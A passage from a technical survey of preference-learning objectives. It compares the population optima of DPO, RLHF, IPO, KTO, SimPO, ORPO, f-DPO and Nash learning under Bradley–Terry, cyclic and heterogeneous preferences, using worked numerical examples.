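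The bounds are much less informative when people are nearly unanimous. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all with log-odds of 8, or 99.97% of the time. Triangle-curl is about 14 and the upper bound on the excess loss is 0.59. But rewards of (8, 0, −8) have an excess loss of only about 0.0005, because predicting a near-certain win for A over C instead of 99.97% hardly affects the loss. We can therefore use triangle-curl to tell reliably whether Bradley–Terry fails, but not always how much the failure matters. Wills and colleagues leave methods for estimating triangle-curl from data to future work, so its size in real preference datasets is unclear.

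### DPO and RLHF fit the same wrong reward

DPO and RLHF still agree when no single reward function explains the preferences, because both fit the same logistic model to the same comparisons. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove in an appendix to *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the two methods give the same policy even when each person has their own reward function. The proof treats one prompt at a time, allows any policy and assumes that the best-fitting rewards are finite.

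### Which wrong reward they fit depends on the pairs

At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each response's reward is zero, so the model predicts the right total number of wins for each response, though not the right number against each opponent. If both responses in a pair come independently from the same distribution, responses with higher overall win rates get higher rewards. Voting theorists call this ranking the Borda count.

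A response's overall win rate depends on which other responses it is compared with. The table shows this for the 70% cycle, with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1.

| Response sampled twice as often as each of the others | Fitted rewards of A, B and C | Policy of both DPO and RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| A | 0, −0.20, 0.20 | 0.116, 0.015, 0.869 |
| B | 0.20, 0, −0.20 | 0.869, 0.116, 0.015 |
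| C | −0.20, 0.20, 0 | 0.015, 0.869, 0.116 |

People's preferences are the same in every row, yet any of the three responses can rank first. For example, sampling C more often favours B because B usually beats C.

If Bradley–Terry held, how often each pair was compared wouldn't matter with unlimited data. RLHF and DPO would then reach the same policy even if the reward model was fitted on one set of pairs and DPO was run on another, as long as each set linked all the responses. When Bradley–Terry doesn't hold, the methods agree in general only if they weight the pairs the same way. Online DPO changes these weights as it trains, so its solution can differ from that of RLHF with a fixed reward model, even if both can represent any policy.

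In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that fitting a reward model minimises the same frequency-weighted KL divergence that Gopalan and colleagues found for DPO. If the preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, the frequency weights affect the solution even when the model class is unrestricted.

Pukdee and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 16 responses. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry preferences so that no reward function fitted them, while keeping the best-fitting reward the same. They then trained a small network on up to 131,072 comparisons from each version. The learned rewards approached the same target in both cases, with final errors of 0.098 for the original preferences and 0.073 for the altered ones. But the predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage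 points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the altered ones. More data improved the estimate of the best-fitting reward but couldn't make that reward fit the altered preferences.

Pukdee and colleagues also identify a way of collecting data that guarantees a Bradley–Terry form. If the preferred response comes from a distribution p₊ and the rejected one independently from p₋, the reward log(p₊/p₋) fits the data exactly. For example, a developer might pair answers from a strong model with answers from a weak one. With π_ref = p₋ and β = 1, the RLHF optimum for this reward is p₊, so both methods would learn to imitate the strong model. The reward fits because of how the developer built the pairs, so the fit isn't evidence that people's preferences are consistent. If the developer instead makes the preferred response by editing the rejected one, the two aren't independent, and they warn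 that the Bradley–Terry model may be misspecified.

### Does a richer representation help?

A reward model typically converts a prompt and response into an internal representation, or embedding, and then turns the embedding into a number. Two responses with the same embedding must therefore get the same reward. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split the excess loss exactly into two parts. Embedding loss comes from treating different responses as identical. Agreement cost is the remaining mismatch between the reward's predictions and people's choices, averaged over responses with the same embedding. They state that the same split applies to DPO.

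Their example is a cycle of three responses in which each beats the next with probability 2/3. An embedding that merges two of the responses averages all the choice probabilities to 1/2. A constant reward fits these averages, so the agreement cost is zero and the embedding loss is 0.038. An embedding that separates all three has no embedding loss, but its agreement cost is at least 0.038 because the best reward is still constant. The richer embedding represents the cycle but does not lower the total.

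Dong and colleagues conclude that very small and very large representations can be suboptimal. In their experiments on synthetic preferences, joke ratings and sushi rankings, total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. But if a richer embedding keeps every distinction that a poorer one makes, it can represent all the same rewards, so its lowest achievable loss can't be higher with unlimited data and an exact fit. Their synthetic embeddings have this property, so any rise in loss there probably comes from how they fitted or estimated the rewards.

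They also use squared sums around triangles to prove a lower bound on the agreement cost. This bound weights each triangle separately, so one nearly unanimous pair doesn't weaken the whole bound, unlike in the bound by Wills and colleagues. It holds only for rewards whose predictions are never more extreme than people's actual choices. Dong and colleagues call this condition mild, but it excludes the best fit in the non-cyclic example above, which predicts 76% for a pair that people split 70 to 30.

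### When people disagree

The shared policy can be wrong even when one reward function fits the pooled choices perfectly. Suppose there are two responses. For 30% of people, response 1 is better by a utility gap of 4, and for the other 70%, response 2 is better by a gap of 1. Each person chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities. On average, response 1 is better by

0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5.

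But the share of choices that go to response 1 is

0.3·σ(4) + 0.7·σ(−1) ≈ 0.483.

The fitted reward gap is the log-odds of this share, about −0.069, so both DPO and RLHF make response 2 more likely than the reference policy does. With a uniform reference and β = 0.1, they give response 1 a probability of 0.33. RLHF with average utility as the reward would give it 0.993.

Preferences between two distinct responses can't form a cycle, so triangle-curl and the lowest achievable excess loss are both zero here. A perfect fit to the pooled choices therefore doesn't show that the reward measures average utility.

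The pooled choices understate the minority's strong preference because choice probabilities level off as the reward gap grows. If the minority's gap rose from 4 to 10, the average advantage of response 1 would rise from 0.5 to 2.3, but its share of choices would rise only from 0.483 to 0.488. In the earlier example with two prompts and one shared policy, RLHF could average reward gaps because its reward model took the prompt as input. Here the reward model's input doesn't include the person's group, so RLHF averages choice frequencies just as DPO does.

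If the minority made up 32.4% of the population, anonymous single comparisons would split 50–50, even though response 1 would still be better by about 0.62 on average across people.

Average utility is a debatable standard. It counts a utility gap of 4 for one person as four times a gap of 1 for another, but in this model a larger gap only means that the person chooses more consistently. The majority prefers response 2, and a developer might want to respect that.

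### Nash learning as a different target

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give up the single reward function. They train a preference model that takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer the first, so it can represent cycles. They then look for the policy with the best worst-case win rate:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(a response from π beats one from π′).

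We can treat preference optimisation as a game between two players who each choose a policy. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching policies alone. Since the players have the same options, the Nash policy wins at least half the time against any opponent.

In the 70% cycle, the Nash policy gives each response a probability of 1/3. Sampling C more often doesn't change this, as long as the preference model is accurate for every pair. Munos and colleagues also consider a population of three equally common types of people whose pooled preferences form a cycle. If one type becomes slightly rarer, the Nash probabilities change slightly, but the policy with the highest expected reward switches abruptly to always giving one response. That comparison leaves out RLHF's KL penalty. Suppose the rarer type's share falls by 3 percentage points, the other two types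 share the difference, and the reference policy is uniform. At β = 1, the RLHF optimum is still close to uniform, at about (0.34, 0.32, 0.33).

The Nash policy and the reward-maximising policy coincide if pooled preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the policy is unrestricted and there is no KL penalty. The response with the highest reward then beats every other at least half the time, so always giving it is both a Nash policy and the limit of RLHF as β approaches zero. (A tie for the highest reward leaves several Nash policies.)

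Maximising expected reward and maximising win rate can favour different policies even under exact Bradley–Terry preferences, as Munos and colleagues point out, if the choice of policies is restricted. Suppose a developer must choose between two policies. The first always gives a response with reward 0. The second gives a response with reward 10 40% of the time and a response with reward −2 otherwise. The second has a higher expected reward, 2.8, but loses 53% of comparisons with the first.

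A KL penalty also separates the two targets. Suppose each player's payoff is their win rate minus λ times their policy's KL divergence from π_ref, plus the same term for the opponent. Against a fixed opponent, the win rate acts as a reward, and the best reply is the RLHF optimum for it. At equilibrium the opponent uses the same policy, so

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp( P(y beats a response from π)/λ ).

The reward therefore depends on the policy. When reward gaps are small, a win rate changes by about a quarter of the gap, so setting λ = β/4 brings this policy close to the RLHF optimum. With larger gaps, the win rate levels off. In the running example with π_ref = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), rewards (0, 1, 2) and β = 1, the regularised Nash policy is about (0.23, 0.30, 0.47), while the RLHF optimum is (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). Nash learning is therefore not another way to reach the RLHF optimum, but it is closely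 related to some other preference losses. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) equates a simple self-play version with online IPO.

Repeated reward fitting can also lead to a Nash policy. Dong and colleagues analyse a process with no reference policy that repeatedly fits a reward and shifts the response distribution towards higher rewards. It can stop only where all the remaining responses have the same reward, which they regard as degenerate. But if all three responses remain in the 70% cycle, equal rewards mean that each wins half its comparisons against the current mixture. That mixture is the Nash policy, though the process may never settle there.

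### Distortion

Gölz and colleagues ask how much average utility each method can lose when people disagree. They scale each person's utilities to lie between 0 and 1, and assume the person prefers x to y with probability σ(b·[u(x) − u(y)]), where b sets how strongly the difference in utility affects the choice. They limit the KL divergence from π_ref instead of penalising it. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best average utility achievable within that limit to the average utility of the method's policy.

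The 30–70 example corresponds to b = 4. The minority's utilities are (1, 0) and the majority's are (0, 0.25), so the averages are 0.3 for response 1 and 0.175 for response 2. Without a KL limit, DPO, RLHF and Nash learning all always give response 2, so the ratio is 0.3/0.175, or about 1.71. Nash learning does no better here because it also relies on pooled choices.

Its advantage is a better worst-case guarantee. The table gives the bounds for unlimited comparisons, where D = b/(4σ(b) − 2), which is close to b/2 when b is large.

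| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | at least about b for large b, at most D² | grows at least exponentially with b |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | at least D | at least D |

The last row holds because disagreement can make the best response impossible to identify, as in the 50–50 split above. If each person makes several comparisons, a method could in principle do better by using the pattern in each person's answers, but the same lower bound applies to RLHF and Nash learning.

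The upper bound for Nash learning has a short proof. For any two policies with average utilities U₁ and U₂, the first one's win rate minus 1/2 is at most (b/4)·U₁ − (σ(b) − 1/2)·U₂. If the first is the Nash policy and the second is the policy with the highest average utility, the first wins at least half the time, so this expression can't be negative. Rearranging gives U₂/U₁ ≤ D. If people choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, b is about 4.6 and D is 2.34.

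RLHF's exponential bound comes from a mismatch between the compared responses and the reference policy. Suppose b = 10 and 0.045% of people have utilities (0, 1, 0) for responses A, B and C, while everyone else has (0.1, 0, 1). People prefer A to B 73% of the time, but almost all comparisons are against C. B beats C 0.050% of the time and A beats C 0.035% of the time, so the fitted reward ranks B above A. If π_ref almost never gives C, the KL limit forces a choice between A and B. RLHF then chooses B, even though A's average utility is about 220 times higher.

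This case is extreme because the construction requires C to be tens of thousands of times more common than A or B in the comparisons. At b ≈ 4.6, with A's utility for the majority again set to 1/b, the ratio reaches only about 6, even with the best choice of minority size. But if the two responses in a pair aren't sampled independently, RLHF's distortion can be arbitrarily large for any b. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the compared responses are sampled independently from π_ref. In that case, the only lower bound they know for RLHF is the one without a KL limit, which is about b.

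## Which other preference losses share the RLHF optimum?

Regularised Nash learning has a different optimum from RLHF even when people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Researchers have also proposed dozens of losses that are much more like DPO, such as IPO, SLiC, KTO, SimPO and ORPO. To isolate the effect of each loss, we can assume the conditions under which DPO matches RLHF: Bradley–Terry preferences, unlimited comparisons that link all the responses, and a policy that can represent any distribution.

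### The ΨPO family

Azar and colleagues define a family of objectives, ΨPO, that covers several of these methods. Take a response y from the policy and an opponent y′ from a fixed distribution μ, which also supplies the compared responses. ΨPO maximises

(average of Ψ(P(y preferred to y′))) − τ·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where Ψ is any non-decreasing function and τ plays the role of β. Let g(y) be the average of Ψ over opponents. The objective is then the RLHF objective with g as the reward, so its optimum is π_ref·exp(g/τ), rescaled to sum to one. Each choice of Ψ turns choice probabilities into rewards in a different way.

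When Ψ is the log-odds, Ψ(p) = log[p/(1 − p)], each term equals r(y) − r(y′) under the Bradley–Terry model. Averaging over opponents y′ drawn from μ gives g(y) = r(y) minus the mean reward under μ. That mean is constant for each prompt, so with τ = β this objective has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO.

The log-odds version matches RLHF less reliably than DPO does. In the earlier example where people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 70% of the time, DPO and RLHF both fit rewards of about (0.58, 0, −0.58) for A, B and C, whereas averaging the log-odds over equally common opponents gives (0.56, 0, −0.56).

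### IPO

Azar and colleagues focused mainly on the simplest choice, Ψ(p) = p, which they call identity preference optimisation (IPO). The reward g(y) is then the response's win rate against μ. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) accordingly presents IPO as the RLHF objective with a different reward. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so IPO's optimum stays close to π_ref when τ is large, even if all the labels for a pair agree.

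In the running example, π_ref = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the rewards of A, B and C are (0, 1, 2). The win rates against opponents drawn from π_ref are about 0.355, 0.569 and 0.760. With τ = 1, IPO's optimum is about (0.427, 0.317, 0.256), while the RLHF optimum with β = 1 is (0.179, 0.292, 0.529).

Most of that difference comes from scale, and setting τ = 0.2 brings IPO to about (0.173, 0.303, 0.524). But no τ gives exact agreement. The reward gaps between A and B and between B and C are equal, whereas the win-rate gaps are 0.215 and 0.190, and dividing both by the same τ can't make them equal. The mismatch grows with the rewards because win rates level off. With rewards of (0, 5, 10), the two win-rate gaps would be 0.396 and 0.250.

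The distribution of opponents, μ, also affects IPO's optimum. If A, B and C were equally common in the comparisons, both win-rate gaps would be 0.204, and IPO with τ = 0.204 would match RLHF exactly. This match depends on the rewards being evenly spaced. Under the same conditions, DPO's optimum doesn't depend on μ.

With only two responses per prompt, there is one gap to match, so some τ works for each prompt, but prompts with different reward gaps need different values. A reward gap of 1 gives a win-rate gap of 0.231 and needs τ = 0.231β, while a reward gap of 4 gives a win-rate gap of 0.482 and needs τ = 0.121β. The single value τ = β/4 nearly works for every prompt only when all reward gaps are small.

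IPO avoids reinforcement learning in the same way as DPO. Write h for log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]. The IPO loss is the average over the dataset of

(h − 1/(2τ))².

Under this loss, the best gap h for a pair depends on how often people prefer each response. If y₁ beats y₂ with probability p, the loss pulls h towards 1/(2τ) in a fraction p of the comparisons and towards −1/(2τ) in the rest. The best value for that pair alone is the average, (p − ½)/τ.

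In the running example with τ = 1, these values are 0.231 for B over A, 0.231 for C over B and 0.381 for C over A. The first two add up to 0.462 rather than 0.381, so no policy can satisfy all three. Minimising the squared loss gives the least-squares compromise, which assigns each response its average over opponents, or win rate. The proof by Azar and colleagues relies on both responses in a pair being drawn independently from μ. If a developer pairs responses in some other way, the compromise generally changes, and IPO no longer optimises win rate against a fixed opponent.

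Azar and colleagues also ran a simulation with four responses and a uniform reference policy, in which DPO and IPO preferred different responses. The fourth response beat each of the others 75% of the time. The first beat the second 99% of the time but lost to the other two 75% of the time. At τ = 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth and DPO the first, which they attributed to the weight DPO gives to the 99% result. That can't be the full explanation if all pairs are equally common, because DPO's fitted rewards then rank responses by total wins. These are 2.25 for the fourth response and 1.49 for the first, so DPO's population optimum also favours the fourth. Uneven sampling or incomplete optimisation must have caused the reported result.

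### A test for convex and other pairwise losses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) observe in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that fitting a reward model is a classification problem, in which the model must predict which of two responses wins. Let u be the policy's implicit reward for the winner minus that for the loser. Any function f that works as a classification loss gives a preference loss, the average of f(u). DPO, IPO and SLiC correspond to three well-known choices of f. They call this family of losses generalised preference optimisation (GPO).

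Under their Theorem 1, the minimiser is the RLHF optimum for a reward function fitted with the same f. This extends the argument used for DPO, because relabelling the reward as an implicit reward doesn't change the fit. Standard RLHF fits its reward model with the logistic loss, so if a developer changes f only in the preference loss, the theorem no longer guarantees that the two methods agree.

If the first response in a pair wins with probability p, the expected loss on that pair is p·f(u) + (1 − p)·f(−u). A loss has the RLHF optimum for all Bradley–Terry preferences exactly when the u that minimises this expected loss is proportional to the log-odds of p, with the same factor for every p. Rescaling β then absorbs the factor.

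| Loss f(u) | Best u for win probability p | Reward gap 1 (p = 0.731) | Reward gap 2 (p = 0.881) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, log(1 + e^(−u)), as in DPO | log[p/(1 − p)] | 1 | 2 |
| Savage, 1/(1 + e^u)² | log[p/(1 − p)] | 1 | 2 |
| Exponential, e^(−u) | ½·log[p/(1 − p)] | 0.5 | 1 |
| Squared, (u − 1)², as in IPO | 2p − 1 | 0.462 | 0.762 |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − u), as in SLiC | 1 if p > ½, −1 if p < ½ | 1 | 1 |

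Losses other than DPO's logistic loss can share the RLHF optimum. The Savage loss, which Tang and colleagues list among those that had no preference-optimisation counterpart, has the same optimum as DPO. The exponential loss has the optimum of RLHF with twice the KL penalty, so halving its β makes it match RLHF with the original penalty.

These losses weigh errors differently, so they reach different solutions when no policy can fit all the pairs. On the 70% preferences above, the Savage loss gives rewards of about (0.60, 0, −0.60), while the logistic loss gives about (0.58, 0, −0.58).

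The hinge loss uses only which response people prefer, not how strongly. In the running example with β = 1, it reaches the RLHF optimum only because its built-in margin of 1 happens to equal the reward gaps. If we double the rewards to (0, 2, 4), the hinge solution stays at (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), while the RLHF optimum moves to (0.037, 0.163, 0.801).

One version of SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) divides the policy's probabilities by π_ref. The original compares the policy's own log-probabilities and adds a separate term to keep the policy near the starting model, so its solution also depends on that term's weight.

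All the smooth losses in the table behave similarly when people are nearly indifferent. When p is close to ½, the best u and the log-odds are both approximately a constant times p − ½, and tuning β removes the difference in constants. Tang and colleagues report that variants of GPO reached similar trade-offs between performance and distance from π_ref, though often at quite different values of β. This is to be expected if most preferences are weak or training makes only small changes.

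### Does a better-behaved loss help?

Two losses with the same optimum may differ in how precisely minimising them locates it. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov examine this through the loss's curvature, which is how quickly its slope changes around the minimum. If a loss is nearly flat there, a policy far from the optimum can still have close to the lowest possible loss.

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (2025) bounds the KL divergence between the loss's ideal policy and one that nearly minimises the loss. The bound gets worse as the loss's curvature falls. The squared loss has constant curvature, while the logistic loss's curvature shrinks exponentially as u grows. The theorem also requires the data to cover the responses that the ideal policy produces.

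They tested this on summarising forum posts, using a 770-million-parameter T5 model and Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge. They tried the logistic and squared losses, each with and without the usual division by the reference policy π_ref.

With the logistic loss, summary quality peaked at around 2,000 steps and then collapsed. With the squared loss, quality rose at a similar rate and stayed high. Dividing by π_ref gave a small but consistent improvement with the squared loss. With the logistic loss, the version without π_ref was slightly better early on, and the version with it was better after about 5,000 steps, but both had collapsed by then.

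| Loss | Final log-ratio gap | Curvature in u at that gap |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic with π_ref (DPO) | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Logistic without π_ref | 72.9 | 0.00068 |
| Squared with π_ref (IPO) | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Squared without π_ref | 4.9 | 2.0 |

The log-ratio gap here is the difference in log-probability between the two responses, with each probability first divided by π_ref in methods that do so. At β = 0.1, a gap of 73.2 means DPO's implicit rewards give the recorded winner a 99.9% probability of being preferred.

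The results are a good reason to consider IPO, but they don't measure the distance to the RLHF optimum, because the theorem's ideal policy is the optimum for the chosen loss. For the squared loss, that policy has the usual RLHF form only if choice probabilities rise linearly with the reward gap. Agarwal and colleagues concede that this assumption is less realistic than the Bradley–Terry model. A developer who switches from DPO to IPO may therefore get closer to a target that differs from RLHF's.

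### KTO and unpaired labels

All the methods so far need pairs of responses. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, needs only individual responses labelled desirable or undesirable. It is named after Kahneman and Tversky, who proposed in prospect theory that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

Let z = log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], and let K be a reference point, typically an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from π_ref. *Direct Image-to-Modern Vietnamese Translation of Han-Nom Manuscripts via Multimodal RLHF Preference Alignment* (2026) gives the losses as

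- λ_D·[1 − σ(β(z − K))] for a desirable response,
- λ_U·[1 − σ(β(K − z))] for an undesirable one,

where λ_D and λ_U are weights. Training treats K as a constant at each step.

Suppose that a response is labelled desirable a fraction d of the time and that both weights are 1. Since σ(−v) = 1 − σ(v), its expected loss is

d + (1 − 2d)·σ(β(z − K)).

If d is below ½, lowering the response's probability always lowers KTO's loss, so the best policy never gives that response. The logistic loss would instead reach its minimum at a finite value that depends on d. KTO's loss measures the probability of misclassifying a response, which makes it less sensitive to wrong labels but leaves it without a minimum at a finite value.

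In the running example, suppose we apply KTO to pairs drawn from π_ref, labelling each winner desirable and each loser undesirable. Response A wins only 35.5% of the time, so KTO reduces its probability to zero. With β = 1 and K equal to the actual KL divergence, the policy settles at about (0, 0.21, 0.79), whereas RLHF gives A a probability of 17.9%. Raising λ_D relative to λ_U lowers the win rate below which KTO removes a response, but doesn't generally recover the RLHF optimum.

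Training on unpaired data can still produce the RLHF optimum. Suppose the log-odds of a desirable label equal r(x, y) minus some threshold for each prompt. If we replace 1 − σ(v) with −log σ(v) and let K be a free constant for each prompt, the optimal β(z − K) equals those log-odds. K accounts for the prompt's threshold, and the resulting policy is the RLHF optimum.

### Changing the penalty

DPO's derivation depends on the KL penalty at only one point, where it solves for the reward. Other penalties allow the same step. An f-divergence is a penalty of the form

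D(π ‖ π_ref) = average of f(π/π_ref) over responses from π_ref,

where f is now a convex function with f(1) = 0, unrelated to the loss f above. Choosing f(w) = w·log w gives the KL divergence of RLHF, and f(w) = −log w gives the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π).

We want to maximise expected reward minus β·D, with probabilities that sum to one. Adding a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint and setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

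r(y) = β·f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ.

The multiplier is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in reward differences, as β·log Z does in DPO. Therefore, f-DPO replaces β·log(π/π_ref) in the logistic loss with β·f′(π/π_ref). For the usual KL, f′(w) = log w + 1, and the 1 also cancels, leaving DPO.

This equation holds only for responses with positive probability. If f′(w) falls to minus infinity as w approaches zero, the optimum gives every response positive probability, provided that π_ref does. Both KL divergences meet this condition, but the pure chi-squared penalty discussed earlier does not.

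For the forward KL, f′(w) = −1/w, and solving for the policy gives

π(y) = β·π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)).

In the running example with β = 1, the probabilities sum to one at λ ≈ 2.353, which gives the earlier optimum of about (0.21, 0.22, 0.57). No other β gives the RLHF optimum, because reward gaps under the forward KL are proportional to gaps in π_ref/π. At the RLHF optimum, those gaps are 1.77 between A and B but 0.65 between B and C.

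The two penalties differ most for low-reward responses. If C's reward rose from 2 to 12, RLHF would give A a probability of 0.0015%, while the forward-KL version would still give it 4.1%. The forward KL averages over π_ref, so it heavily penalises a policy that almost never produces a response common under π_ref.

Like DPO, each version of f-DPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with the matching penalty. It shares the optimum of standard RLHF only when that penalty is KL(π ‖ π_ref).

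### Removing the reference policy

Keeping π_ref loaded during training takes a lot of memory, and some methods drop it. If we delete π_ref from the DPO loss and change nothing else, the population optimum is proportional to exp(r/β), which is the RLHF optimum for a uniform reference policy. In the running example, this optimum is (0.090, 0.245, 0.665), and π_ref's bias toward A no longer affects it.

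SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, makes two further changes. It divides each log-probability by the response's length in tokens, |y|, and subtracts a margin γ > 0 from the winner's lead. Its loss is the average of

−log σ( β·log π(y_w|x)/|y_w| − β·log π(y_l|x)/|y_l| − γ ).

First set γ to zero. The loss is lowest when β·log π(y)/|y| equals the reward plus a constant c for each prompt, so

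π(y) = exp( |y|·(r(y) + c)/β ).

In SimPO the constant c multiplies the response length, so it shifts probability between short and long responses, whereas in DPO it has no effect on the policy. For a finite set of responses, exactly one value of c makes the probabilities sum to one, so SimPO without a margin has a unique population optimum.

SimPO's optimum depends on response length even when people don't care about length. Suppose there are only two possible responses, one of 10 tokens and one of 20, and people like them equally. SimPO's loss is lowest when both have the same average log-probability per token, so the longer response's probability is the square of the shorter one's. This gives the shorter response a probability of 0.618 and the longer one 0.382, regardless of π_ref. RLHF would keep the probabilities that π_ref gave them.

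SimPO also subtracts the margin γ from the winning response's score in each comparison, so the best score gap is no longer the log-odds. With γ = 1, the best gap is 1.65 for a reward gap of 1 and 2.88 for a reward gap of 2. Two steps of 1.65 make 3.30, not 2.88, so no assignment of scores satisfies all the pairs in the running example, even though the preferences fit Bradley–Terry perfectly. The solution is then a compromise that depends on which pairs are common.

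Yang and colleagues write that SimPO can't be called equivalent to any KL-regularised reward-maximising objective. The one exception is when γ = 0 and all responses to a prompt have the same length. SimPO then has the same optimum as RLHF with a uniform reference policy and a penalty of β/|y|. In practice, developers use SimPO with a nonzero γ and responses of different lengths. Agarwal and colleagues' theory covers removing π_ref but excludes SimPO because of its length normalisation.

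ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), from Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), also has no reference policy. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) describes ORPO's two loss terms as a standard language-modelling loss on the winning response and a preference term based on odds ratios. The odds of a response are π(y)/(1 − π(y)).

The language-modelling term alone would make the policy copy the distribution of winners, which is (0.355, 0.342, 0.304) in the running example with pairs from π_ref. The preference term alone would make the difference in log-odds between two responses equal their difference in reward, which gives (0.141, 0.309, 0.549). Increasing the weight on the preference term moves the solution from the first distribution towards the second. π_ref affects the solution only through the responses that people compared.

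### Sampling from the current policy

IPO's reward is the win rate against a fixed set of opponents. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) keep the same loss but draw both responses in each pair from the current policy and use a preference model to label them. The gradient ignores how changing the policy also changes the pairs.

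Training can stop only where the policy is optimal for the pairs it currently generates, so the opponents in IPO's optimum must come from the policy itself. This is the condition for the regularised Nash policy in the previous section, with τ in place of λ. Calandriello and colleagues prove the stronger result that the expected gradient of online IPO points in the same direction as that of self-play, where a policy improves its payoff against a copy of itself. The two methods therefore follow the same path if they use exact gradients, small enough steps and suitably scaled learning rates.

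Moving IPO online changes its solution little in the running example, where preferences are Bradley–Terry, but changes it a lot when preferences are cyclic. In the running example at τ = 0.25, offline IPO with opponents from π_ref gives (0.225, 0.319, 0.456) and online IPO gives (0.231, 0.300, 0.468). In the 70% cycle with a uniform reference policy, C sampled twice as often as A or B, and τ = 0.025, offline IPO gives (0.016, 0.867, 0.117), almost the same as DPO at β = 0.1. Online IPO's only stopping point there gives each response probability 1/3.

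Munos and colleagues had proposed a more general algorithm, Nash-MD, in which the opponent is a mixture of the current policy and π_ref, with probabilities proportional to π^(1−α)·π_ref^α for α between 0 and 1. Calandriello and colleagues' IPO-MD samples both responses from this mixture. It has the same stopping point as the policy-gradient version of Nash-MD for the same τ and α. Mixing that stopping point with π_ref in the same proportions gives the Nash policy for a penalty of τ/(1 − α), though the stopping point itself isn't the Nash policy for τ when α is above zero. The gradients of the two algorithms no longer match, because IPO-MD averages over responses from the mixture and Nash-MD averages over responses from the policy.

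Under Bradley–Terry, the RLHF optimum is a stopping point of online DPO because it is the best fit on every pair, however the policy changes the mix of pairs. Calandriello and colleagues prove that, with two responses, the regularised Nash policy is never a stopping point of online DPO at the same penalty unless people are indifferent between the two. With a reward gap of 1, a uniform reference policy and a penalty coefficient of 1, online DPO gives the better response a probability of 0.731, while online IPO gives it 0.558.

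They also compared the online methods on news summaries, using a 770-million-parameter policy, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. The judge preferred online IPO to online DPO 60.8% of the time, to Nash-MD 62.1% and to a reinforcement-learning baseline 79.1%. IPO-MD beat Nash-MD 60.8% of the time. This is consistent with the theory, which gives both methods the same stopping points, because they chose τ, α and the number of training steps separately for each method. The margin over reinforcement learning is hard to interpret because they fixed that baseline based on its performance after 10,000 steps, then chose the other methods' checkpoints, from up to 30,000 steps, by how well those checkpoints did against it.

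In the same experiments, IPO and DPO behaved similarly at small values of τ, but IPO's performance fell much faster as τ increased. The difference in scale explains at least part of this. For weak preferences, IPO moves log-probabilities only about a quarter as far as DPO does with the same coefficient, so at equal τ, IPO has a much stronger penalty.

### Frameworks that sort the losses

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) says that DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO can all be seen as instances of ΨPO, but this is only loosely true. If two responses have the same chance of winning against each opponent, every ΨPO objective keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in π_ref. SimPO can change that ratio, as the example with 10 and 20 tokens shows. KTO can give a response zero probability, which ΨPO never does when Ψ is finite and π_ref is positive.

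*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) presents Opal, an algorithm meant to determine whether two preference losses are equivalent. Opal writes each loss as a gap between two scores, followed by operations that add a term, change the weight or apply a monotone function. If the weight depends only on the prompt and the added terms are differences between scores, Opal reduces the loss to a standard form. It classifies two methods as equivalent when their standard forms match. Of 33 methods, 25 reduce to 14 distinct forms, and ten share DPO's form.

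Some of Opal's classifications agree with the calculations above. It separates IPO and f-DPO from DPO, and it finds that KTO has no standard form because its weights depend on the particular responses. But it also puts Nash-MD in the same class as DPO. Gaikwad writes that equivalent methods share the same global optimum, yet the optima in the two-response example are 0.731 for DPO and 0.558 for Nash-MD. Opal also puts SimPO and ORPO in one class, although SimPO normalises by length and ORPO adds a language-modelling term.

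The trouble seems to be that Opal compares only preference orderings and best decisions, which is how Gaikwad defines equivalence. Two policies can rank all responses identically while giving them very different probabilities. Opal also can't compare any of these losses with RLHF itself. It labels RLHF with PPO "irreducible", but Gaikwad explains that this means only that the method has no pairwise gap to analyse, so the label isn't evidence against the equivalence of DPO and RLHF.

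### Comparison of the losses

The formulas in the table apply when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, unlimited comparisons link all the responses, and the policy is unrestricted. Each needs rescaling to sum to one, except those for f-DPO and SimPO, where λ and c do this.

| Loss | Population optimum | Equal to the RLHF optimum? | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | π_ref·exp(r/β) | Yes | Same β and π_ref as RLHF |
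| ΨPO with log-odds | π_ref·exp(r/τ) | Yes | τ = β |
| Savage loss | π_ref·exp(r/β) | Yes | Same β and π_ref as RLHF |
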